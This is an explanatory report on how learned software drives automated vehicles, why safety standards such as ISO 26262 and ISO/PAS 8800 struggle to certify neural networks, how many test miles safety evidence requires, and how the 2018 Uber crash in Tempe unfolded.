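# Machine learning in automated driving and the safety of human supervision and takeover

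## What drives an automated vehicle, and what is left for the person?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose sensors, computers and software can do some or all of the driving. The term covers private cars that hold their lane and speed on a motorway while the driver watches, and taxis that cross a city with nobody behind the wheel. Engineers used to write most of the driving software as explicit rules, but they have replaced more and more of it with learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most of these vehicles still need a person, but the person's role varies greatly.

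SAE International, the engineering society whose vocabulary the industry uses, separates choosing a destination from the "dynamic driving task". *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, explains that this task has two parts. The tactical part is noticing what matters on the road and planning a movement. The operational part is constantly making small corrections to steering and speed to carry out the plan. People do both together, mostly without thinking about it, while software has traditionally worked in stages.

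### One camera frame, four stages

Suppose a car is doing 40 km/h down a street where a van has stopped, and a pedestrian is about to walk out from behind the van. One of the car's cameras captures the scene. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a single camera produces 20 to 40 megabytes of data a second. At 40 km/h the car covers a metre in 90 milliseconds, so if the controls are to respond every metre, all the processing from camera image to braking has to finish within that time.

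Perception comes first. Software identifies road edges, lane markings and objects in camera images and combines them with readings from other sensors, such as radar, which tracks speed, and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. It also works out where the car is from satellite positioning and often a detailed stored map. The result is like an annotated plan of the street that shows, for example, where a van is standing and where a person is walking.

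Prediction then estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds. The van will probably stay put, but the pedestrian may step into the lane. Planning chooses a manoeuvre, here slowing to give way, and sets an exact path, often as a series of points the car should reach at set times. Control converts the path into steering angle, throttle and brake, and keeps correcting as the car responds.

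Learned components entered this chain largely through perception. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, used separate models in its early system to detect pedestrians, track cars and handle traffic lights, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Programmers wrote the interfaces between the stages and had to decide what information to pass along. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a vehicle record that holds the vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. Later stages never received information that had no field in the record. Much of the planning and control also consisted of rules written by programmers.

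Separate stages are easier to debug, which is why Tesla once preferred them, according to its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy. But an error in perception carries through to every later stage, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) adds that hand-written rules and interfaces often fail in complex or rare situations. Developers have therefore extended machine learning to later stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned component that both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Explicit rules now serve mostly as limits, and a separate layer checks each proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law before the car follows it.

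### How training works, and why nobody can read the result

An end-to-end model is one learned system that turns sensor data into a driving path or controls, without separately engineered stages. The idea is decades old, but Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it had seen no real deployment. Tesla began sending one to customers early in 2024. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes the release notes for version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which describe "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips".

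The simplest way to train such a network is imitation. Engineers collect recordings of people driving and pair what the sensors picked up with what the driver then did. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training is a search for weights that make the network's output resemble the driver's. In a basic version, the program tries to make this quantity small:

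$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the sensor data from one recording, $y_i$ is the path the human driver took, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the path the network produces, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $N$ is the number of recordings. At the start, the weights are arbitrary and the paths are nonsense. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. It moves every weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process many times with more recordings. Production systems use more elaborate measures of error, but the procedure is much the same.

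A system trained to imitate human drivers can also learn their bad habits. InsideEVs reported that during a demonstration of version 12, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that in Tesla's data only 0.5 percent of people come to a full stop.

Reinforcement learning does not need human examples. The model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. Waymo also uses this method, with a second model, the Critic, grading the driving. Its largest models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their output.

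The resulting system has no rule for roundabouts that anyone could look up. Elon Musk said at the same demonstration, "There is no line of code that says there is a roundabout." Whether the car waits or goes depends on the combined effect of what may be billions of weights. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to say why the car waited. ITF likewise says, in discussing access to code, that even a system's designer may not be able to explain a particular output.

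Companies disagree about how much of the driving a single network should do. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" properly describes a way of training, in which the error signal passes back through the whole system, and that a system with separate modules can also be trained this way. Waymo's system has a fast module that fuses the sensor data, a slower one that interprets the scene as a whole, and a third that turns their output into predictions and a path. The fast module also produces an explicit list of objects, so engineers can check whether it missed a pedestrian. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Thirumalai is not neutral, since the standards Waymo recommends would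 favour the company with the longest record. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on the single-network approach. Understanding AI says both camps probably exaggerate the difference, and notes that Wayve's own diagram of its single network includes a "safety expert sub-system". That seems fair, since learned weights produce the path in all of these systems.

Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, also produce language. They start from a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. Hu and colleagues write the models' general form as $a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$. The inputs $x$ are camera images, the car's speed and steering, and perhaps an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". The backbone $F$ processes these inputs, and the head $H$ converts the result into an action $a_t$ at time $t$. The action may be a sentence, a series of path points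 or a direct command to the pedals and steering.

Language models can supply general knowledge for situations that rarely appear in recordings of ordinary driving. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead, where it is sensible to turn round even if the lane is clear. But Waymo finds language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so it uses one for hints about the scene and leaves quick reactions to a faster module. The chip maker NVIDIA reports better timing for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a model that writes out its reasoning and plans a path. In road tests it took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about 1.1 metres. NVIDIA also had to train the model specifically to make its written reasoning agree with its driving, so the two can evidently disagree. It reports a 37 percent improvement in consistency.

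This kind of model is already in ordinary cars. The Chinese manufacturer XPeng began installing its second-generation version across its whole range on September 22, 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026).

### Cars that change after sale

Software came into cars piecemeal. Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control were among the early cases, and ITF recounts how they already pushed safety testing beyond the test track and into simulation. Driver assistance added more software. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code, which covered only driving on city streets and not the brakes, battery or screens. Musk said the new version had "basically none" of that code, although the software was doing at least as much of the driving, so line counts are no longer very informative. Computing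 power may now be a better gauge. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports that BMW's new generation of cars has a central computer for assisted and automated driving with about twenty times the performance of its predecessor.

Manufacturers can replace this software after the sale by sending the car an over-the-air update through its wireless connection. For example, Tesla's update 2023.44.30.20 installed the new driving network and also carried out a safety recall by enlarging the text of three warning indicators, according to the copy of the release notes at Not a Tesla App, a site that tracks the company's software. The owner had nothing further to do for the recall. But the update also changed how the car drove through town, so a driver who was used to the old version had to learn how the new one behaved.

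ITF says that the code in an automated vehicle may reconfigure itself using data it gathers on the road, so that the car soon differs from the one a regulator approved. Waymo, by contrast, says it collects data from its fleet, retrains its models, tests them in simulation, and releases the new version only after a safety review. By this account, the weights change between releases and not during a drive. Waymo can speak only for its own fleet, but Tesla's and XPeng's numbered releases fit the same pattern. Regulators face the same difficulty in either case, because the car will be running different software two years after approval.

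### What each level asks of the person

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 0 and 1 leave most of the driving to the driver, and Level 5, which would work anywhere, has not yet been achieved. The most useful distinction among Levels 2, 3 and 4 is what the person has to do.

| Level | The person's part while the system drives | What happens when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
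| Level 2 (partial automation) | Watches the road and stays responsible throughout | The driver steps in, with or without a warning |
| Level 3 (conditional automation) | May look away, but must be able to resume driving | The car asks the person to take over |
| Level 4 (high automation) | Nothing | The car brings itself to safety |

Every system at these levels has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, had a very small one in the United States. It covered specific stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. When a Level 3 car is about to leave its domain, or meets a problem it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, a signal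 to the person to resume driving. If nobody responds, the car has to stop safely by itself. This requirement is one reason the technology costs so much. Drive Pilot had back-up steering, brakes and power supply so that one fault would not leave the car without control while its driver was looking elsewhere.

From 2024, BMW for a while offered both Level 2 and Level 3 automation in its 7 Series. The Level 2 system, Highway Assistant, works at up to 130 km/h and, according to BMW Group, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for longer periods if they keep paying attention. The Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, worked only in slow traffic on approved stretches of German motorway, at up to 60 km/h. In a jam, the driver could look away and read messages. Once traffic sped up, the car still steered, but the driver had to go back to watching the road. The driver therefore had more responsibility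 at higher speeds, where there is less time to correct a mistake.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Level 4 service is growing. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The California regulator's figures show 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state in September, or about 51,000 a day (discussed in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles. They have no driver to take over, though remote staff can give them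 guidance.

Carmakers have pulled back from Level 3 in the markets where it had advanced furthest, and buyers in Germany and the United States can no longer order it on the models that introduced it there. In early 2026, according to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*, only BMW and Mercedes offered it in Germany, BMW at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes at up to 95 km/h. Mercedes's Drive Pilot was then the only Level 3 system certified for American drivers. Mercedes later left it out of the revised S-Class, and BMW stopped offering its system in mid-2026. Stellantis, the group behind Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in 2025 that its own system was ready but shelved it before any customer could buy it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

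The reasons for the withdrawals were commercial. According to BMWBLOG, BMW told investors and the press that demand was too weak for the system to be profitable. Its customers had been paying the equivalent of 146,000 Czech crowns, roughly €6,000, for a function that worked only in one country and in slow traffic. In the United States, Mercedes charged for the hardware and then $2,500 a year. Both companies say they will return to Level 3, and *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) confirms that BMW is still developing it. BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, pointed to rapid progress in China, and the withdrawals in Europe and America don't show whether buyers can get Level 3 there or in Japan.

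Both German manufacturers have turned to more capable Level 2 systems. Mercedes markets its MB.Drive Assist Pro as "Level 2++", a term that isn't part of SAE's scale. The system is meant to drive from door to door, and Langness (2026) tried it in San Francisco traffic in November for *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is also Level 2, as the word "Supervised" in its current name indicates, and in April it reached the Netherlands, its first European country. In these cars the software handles city streets as well as motorways, a far larger domain than any Level 3 system had. The driver must watch the whole time and, as Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* points out, must step in when there is danger even if the car has not signalled a problem.

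## Why is learned software hard to prove safe?

Before any of their software was learned, carmakers had a settled method for making it safe, the standard ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011. The standard is about functional safety, which means keeping the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems at a reasonable level. Part 6 covers software, and ISO published the current edition of that part in 2018 and confirmed it in 2024.

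### From a hazard to a line of code

In a modern car, for example, the accelerator pedal sends a signal to a computer that sets the engine's torque, so a software fault could make the car surge forward. Engineers list that hazard, set a safety goal for it, and turn the goal into a requirement with numbers. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) gives one such requirement, that the car's acceleration must not exceed the driver's request by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. A designer assigns this to a monitoring routine, which compares the pedal position with the estimated torque and reduces engine power if the two don't match. A programmer writes the routine, a colleague reads it line by line, and a tester feeds it a false torque value and times the response.

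Anyone can later trace a line of that code back to the hazard it guards against. Engineers draw the process as a V, with increasingly detailed design down the left side, code at the bottom, and tests of progressively larger assemblies up the right. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in Part 6 that support this process, from coding rules to types of test. Some are very strict. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) mentions a ban on code that can never run and, depending on the risk, a requirement that tests exercise every statement or every branch. The hazards, requirements and test results together support a safety case, a documented argument that the product is acceptably safe.

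This process doesn't require anyone to measure how often the finished routine fails. It relies on the principle, as Salay and Czarnecki describe it, that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. That assumption is reasonable for a routine that compares two numbers.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

Software that must brake for pedestrians may use a trained network instead of code. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how the standard applies to such a replacement. Mohseni's group, which includes engineers at NVIDIA, later built on their findings.

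"Identify pedestrians" is a sound requirement, and an engineer can trace it to the hazard of hitting one. The next step is to specify completely what counts as a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that. The word covers a child on a scooter, a person in a wheelchair and a road worker bent over a drain. Salay and colleagues, following a 2012 argument by Spanfelner and others, suggest that such a human category may be impossible to specify in full. People seem to learn these categories partly from examples, which is also why developers turned to machine learning to identify pedestrians.

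Some rules about pedestrians are reliable. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so software can reject taller detections. That removes some false alarms but does not help when the network misses a person. Where no such rule exists, the training set has to stand in for a specification. It is a poor substitute because a specification applies to every possible input, while the training set contains only the scenes that somebody collected, few of them dangerous. Developers can at least write requirements for the data, such as how many night scenes or wheelchair users it must contain, and check that the data meets them.

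The chain breaks again at the code review, because nobody can read a network's weights as one reads a program. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard this puts out of reach. For each risk class $a$ they computed a score:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

Here $m$ runs over the methods in Part 6, and $C(m)$ is 1 if a method still works and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. They scored verification, meaning checks of each design step against the one before, separately from testing. For software that people can read but that has no specification, about half of the methods in each group, by weight, still work. For software that has a specification but that people can't read, 97 percent of the testing methods still work but only 26 percent of the verification methods do. They scored the effects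 of a missing specification and unreadable software separately, but a pedestrian detector has both problems.

According to the 2017 paper, about 40 percent of the techniques for individual software units don't apply to learned components. That count is a crude measure, because some techniques matter more than others. One of those that don't apply is a rule against using a variable name twice, and its loss hardly matters compared with the loss of the design review. Researchers have tried to replace the review with tools that highlight the parts of an image a network responded to. One such tool showed that a network trained to steer responded to lanes, road edges and parked cars. According to Mohseni and colleagues, designers mainly use these tools to improve their networks, and nobody has shown that the explanations are complete enough for a safety assessment.

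Engineers normally divide a large program into parts small enough to understand and test. An end-to-end model is a single trained network, so any such parts emerge from training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. Tesla began sending an end-to-end network to customers about seven years later.

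In ordinary code, a coverage tool reports which branches the tests have not entered, so the tester can write tests for them. A network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so testing it on one photograph can run nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one. Researchers have proposed recording which of a network's internal units each test activates, but activating all of them would still not show that the network's answers are right. Proving mathematically how a network will behave is possible for small networks with few inputs, but so far it is very hard for large ones that process camera images.

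Developers measure accuracy on a large set of images not used in training. Mohseni and colleagues call this measure important but "definitely insufficient" for safety, because the error rate on the road can be higher than on the test set. The test images usually come from the same cities, cameras and seasons as the training images, so a good score is evidence of how the software will perform in similar scenes, but only weak evidence of how it will perform on a street where snow has covered the kerbs.

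### How the driver lowers the rating

Before development starts, engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, and the rating determines how much rigour the function needs. Severity ranges from S1 (light or moderate injury) to S3 (injury that the victim may not survive). Exposure is the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault would do harm, and ranges from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability is the chance that the driver or someone else averts the harm, and ranges from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

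*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The level depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives the highest level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a sum of 6 or less is rated QM, for quality management, and the standard requires no safety work beyond the company's normal quality control.

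So each step in controllability changes the required level by one. If engineers rate a severe and common hazard C2, "normally controllable", instead of C3, the software needs to meet only level C instead of D. According to Monkhouse, the standard relies on more than 90 percent of drivers to keep control in any hazard rated below C3. Engineers usually rate controllability by expert judgement, based on their experience of how cars handle. Monkhouse defends this for conventional cars, whose controls have barely changed in a century. Some ratings have better support, from a European project that used vehicle simulations to check the assumed link between controllability and accidents. For the hazards it simulated, the results correlated with the experts' desk ratings.

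The judgement is much less reliable when the car is steering. The engineers who devised these ratings assumed that the driver is already in control and aware of the traffic. Monkhouse gives the example of lane-keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. A driver who needs that help may well have stopped paying attention, and so can't be counted on if the system fails. Salay and colleagues add that drivers may come to overestimate the system and stop monitoring it, or lose some of their skill. Monkhouse points out that the industry treats the driver as both a source of error that automation should remove and a safeguard against the automation's errors.

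Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, work through an example in which a Level 2 system allows hands-off driving only on motorways. Its software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the function, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which totals 6 and gives a rating of QM. With C3 the total would be 7, which requires ASIL A. They also justify the QM rating by saying the function is "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for switching it on in the right place.

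That reason confuses the driver's responsibility, which is set by rules, with controllability, which should be an estimate of what drivers actually manage to do. A driver who has both hands off the wheel and may not know which roads the system supports is still responsible. Abbaspour and colleagues make much the same objection to their own rating, and say that QM parts are common in the perception software of driver assistance. In the same car, the steering hardware may well have to meet level D, because the standard treats some kinds of unwanted steering as among the worst hazards. The network that decides where to steer can then receive far less scrutiny than the motor that turns the wheels. Experiments are needed to find out whether nine in ten drivers would catch the network's mistakes.

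### What the newer standards add

A network can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when its hardware and code work as designed, so the miss isn't a malfunction under ISO 26262. In 2022, ISO published a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains the standard's main idea, the triggering condition, which is a circumstance, such as low sun, that exposes a weakness in the system. When developers find a triggering condition, they change the design or restrict the operational design domain. They then have to argue that the conditions they haven't found are unlikely enough to accept. The standard requires further analysis of any hazard that could injure someone and isn't trivially controllable, so the QM rating in the hands-off example isn't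 sufficient.

ISO 21448 doesn't include a method for setting the number that counts as "unlikely enough", which Burton and McDermid regard as a serious gap. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that a developer may use, including that the new system should be at least as safe overall as what it replaces, and that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A system that halves road deaths meets the first principle but could fail the second if a cheap extra sensor would save still more people.

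ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the first of these ISO documents written for AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full standard, and it works alongside the other two. It extends the V to cover data. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component, use those to set requirements for the training data, and keep the links traceable in both directions. They must also monitor the system on the road. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the main standards and finds that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the many-layered kind now used for perception. It judges ISO/PAS 8800 the most thorough on machine learning, though still incomplete.

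Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate such requirements for the software that decides whether a car is on a supported road. The software must be right at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one wrong classification in ten hours of driving. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing within 100 milliseconds. Elsewhere they mention, also as an illustration, an overall target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours of driving covers 1,000 kilometres, so the software could be wrong a thousand times as often as the target allows undesired events. Some of those errors would be harmless, but other safeguards, including the driver in a Level 2 car, would have to catch the rest.

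Developers also have a good deal of discretion over the safety requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the specification to software that estimates a battery's charge, notes that developers may need to adjust the requirements if the AI can't meet them. The adjustment could be a sensible restriction, such as a lower top speed, or simply a weaker target. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that existing standards don't yet deal adequately with the slowness of language models or with keeping their behaviour in line with human values. A carmaker that builds on another company's language model also depends on that company for part of its safety evidence.

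ISO/PAS 8800 has been listed as "to be revised" since February 10, 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry, which also shows that two preliminary projects to replace it were abandoned. Work on a technical report about evaluating AI safety in road vehicles began in June, according to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* from the German standards body DIN. A revision of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July, and ISO says its scope includes remote assistance.

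The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. On October 14, 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which includes change management. In January 2024, the safety company UL wrote in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* that the new edition would adapt the software part to machine learning and would not appear before 2027.

### How many miles would be enough?

If nobody can show that the software is safe by examining it, the obvious alternative is to drive the car and count the crashes. This is difficult because fatal crashes are rare. Human drivers in the United States have very roughly one per 100 million miles.

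Suppose a system has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, each independent of the others. The probability of driving $N$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda N}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for $\lambda$:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

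If a test fleet drives $N$ miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is $3/N$ per mile. This means that if the true rate were higher, the fleet would complete that distance without a failure less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1 failure per 100 million miles requires 300 million miles without a failure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

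The 300-million-mile requirement assumes no fatal crashes. After one, the same calculation requires about 474 million miles. A system twice as safe as the benchmark would still average 1.5 fatal crashes in 300 million miles, and would have only about a 22 percent chance of having none. The title of Waymo's 2026 report cites 200 million driverless miles, a very long distance for this industry. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the human figure.

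The formula also assumes that the miles are alike. Even a large number of miles in dry, sunny suburbs is weak evidence of safety on icy motorways. For Level 2 cars, the record measures the software and the supervising driver together. If the driver corrects a dangerous mistake in time, the mile counts as safe, so the record can't show how the software would do alone or with a less attentive driver.

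### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout the 300 million miles. Suppose a fleet covers 5 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then drives only 30 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on each version's fatal crash rate is 10 per 100 million miles, ten times the benchmark. Running the fleet for longer at this update rate doesn't lower that bound.

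A company could add up the miles driven by all versions of its software as evidence of safety. That is fair if each new version is at least as safe as the last, but the company still has to show this. An engineer can often argue that changing one routine in conventional software does not affect the others, but retraining may alter every weight in a network. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a structurally different network even from the same data, because many sets of weights fit about equally well, and that this makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The new version may do better on average and still fail at a junction that the old one handled.

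Miles driven with the old version should still count as some evidence about the new one, because two versions trained on mostly the same data by the same people probably share many strengths and weaknesses. There is no agreed way to determine how much those miles should count. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to approve a modified AI system again before it goes back on the road. Developers still largely decide what evidence is enough for that approval.

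Safety evidence also becomes outdated when the software stays the same, because cities rebuild junctions, new kinds of scooter appear, and the public may become less tolerant of crashes. Burton and McDermid therefore want developers and regulators to keep reassessing a system after it goes on sale. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS, an established method for building safety arguments about machine learning, for concentrating on the development phase.

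### Evidence that doesn't need 300 million miles

Developers have several ways to address the mileage problem. One is simulation, which provides the cheapest test miles. A company can run a new version of its software through millions of recorded or invented scenes overnight and compare it with the old version in the same situations, which is especially useful for checking updates. But a billion simulated miles put a bound only on the crash rate in the simulator. How well that bound applies to the road depends on how realistic the simulated sensors and pedestrians are, and the simulator won't include situations that nobody recorded or imagined.

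Scenario testing uses real or simulated miles more efficiently by concentrating on the dangerous moments. The overall crash rate is a sum over types of situation:

$$\lambda = \sum_s e_s\, p_s$$

Here $e_s$ is how often per mile a car meets situation $s$, and $p_s$ is the probability that it crashes in that situation. Suppose cars meet a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van once every 10,000 miles. If testers stage this 3,000 times without a collision, the upper bound on $p_s$ is 1 in 1,000, so there is at most one such crash per 10 million miles. Showing the same thing would take 30 million miles of ordinary driving. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers working under ISO 21448 use this approach to divide an overall safety target into targets for classes of scenario. The weakness of this method is that the sum leaves out situations nobody thought of, and Burton and McDermid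 expect that some unknown triggering conditions will always remain.

Another approach is to count less severe crashes, which are more frequent. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once per million miles, 3 million miles without one are enough to show a lower rate, so a large fleet can produce useful figures within weeks. Published comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers rely heavily on such crashes. These comparisons are good evidence about the crashes they count, but drawing conclusions about deaths from them requires assuming that rates of minor and fatal crashes are related for software as they are for people. That assumption might be wrong, because a car that never bumps a parked car at walking pace could still, very occasionally, fail to detect a lorry across the road when driving at 70 mph.

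Engineers can also design the car to depend less on any one network. Salay and colleagues suggest using two pedestrian detectors trained on different data. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Independence is doubtful, though, because the same darkness or heavy rain can hide a person from both. Salay and colleagues also suggest keeping the learned component within a fixed envelope of safe behaviour, an idea that Waymo's separate checking layer follows.

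None of these replies is conclusive alone, so developers combine them in a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard, is built around safety cases and ties each one to a particular use in a specified environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A developer might claim that its taxi is safe around pedestrians in one city, and support this with scenario tests, simulation, crash figures and a description of the back-up sensors. The standard prescribes topics that the argument must address, as UL explains, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward one. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends using UL 4600 with a newer ISO document for Levels 3 to 5, and describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for those levels.

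The reliability of a safety case depends on how well people test its reasoning, and most of those people may work for the developer. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes a detailed technical assessment by experts within the development team and an audit that mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable. The developer doesn't have to show the case's technical content to the public or any outside party. UL 4600 also covers only products that operate without human supervision, so it excludes Level 2 cars, even when they run the same kind of learned software.

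## How do learned driving systems fail without warning?

In a silent failure, a driving system misperceives the road or makes a wrong plan but keeps driving and issues no takeover request. This can happen even when all the sensors and computers are working normally. The driver must then notice the mistake without any warning from the car before correcting it. The best-documented case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, because the car logged how its software classified the victim in the seconds before impact, and investigators published the log.

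### Tempe, March 18, 2018

A test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The table below condenses the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

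| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
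| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds |

The car was traveling at about 44 mph, or 65 feet per second, and was roughly 350 feet away when its radar first detected her. It had plenty of room to stop, but the software took more than four seconds to predict that she would cross its path.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the series of positions where the sensors had already found it, and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

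Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated Herzberg as a new, motionless object each time. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software had a little history to use, but it also applied the goal assigned to that label and predicted that a "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the next lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. She was walking from the car's left to its right, and 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around her on the right.

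By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. A rule called action suppression then kept the car from braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while the system checked the hazard and calculated another path. The system didn't alert the operator when this pause began. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

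When the pause ended, another rule limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. If the system couldn't avoid a collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking as hard as the limits allowed to make the impact less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

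### What the software had learned and what engineers wrote

The unstable labels came from classification, the learned part of the system. The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the design of Uber's system, which made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. So even the learned part reflected an engineering decision about what it would have to handle.

The crash required both an unstable classification and a rule, written by engineers, that discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed. The object was moving sideways across the road towards the car's lane, which made it a hazard whatever its label. If the software had kept the earlier positions, it could have projected the object's path and found that it crossed the car's. The rule would have been harmless if the label had stayed the same.

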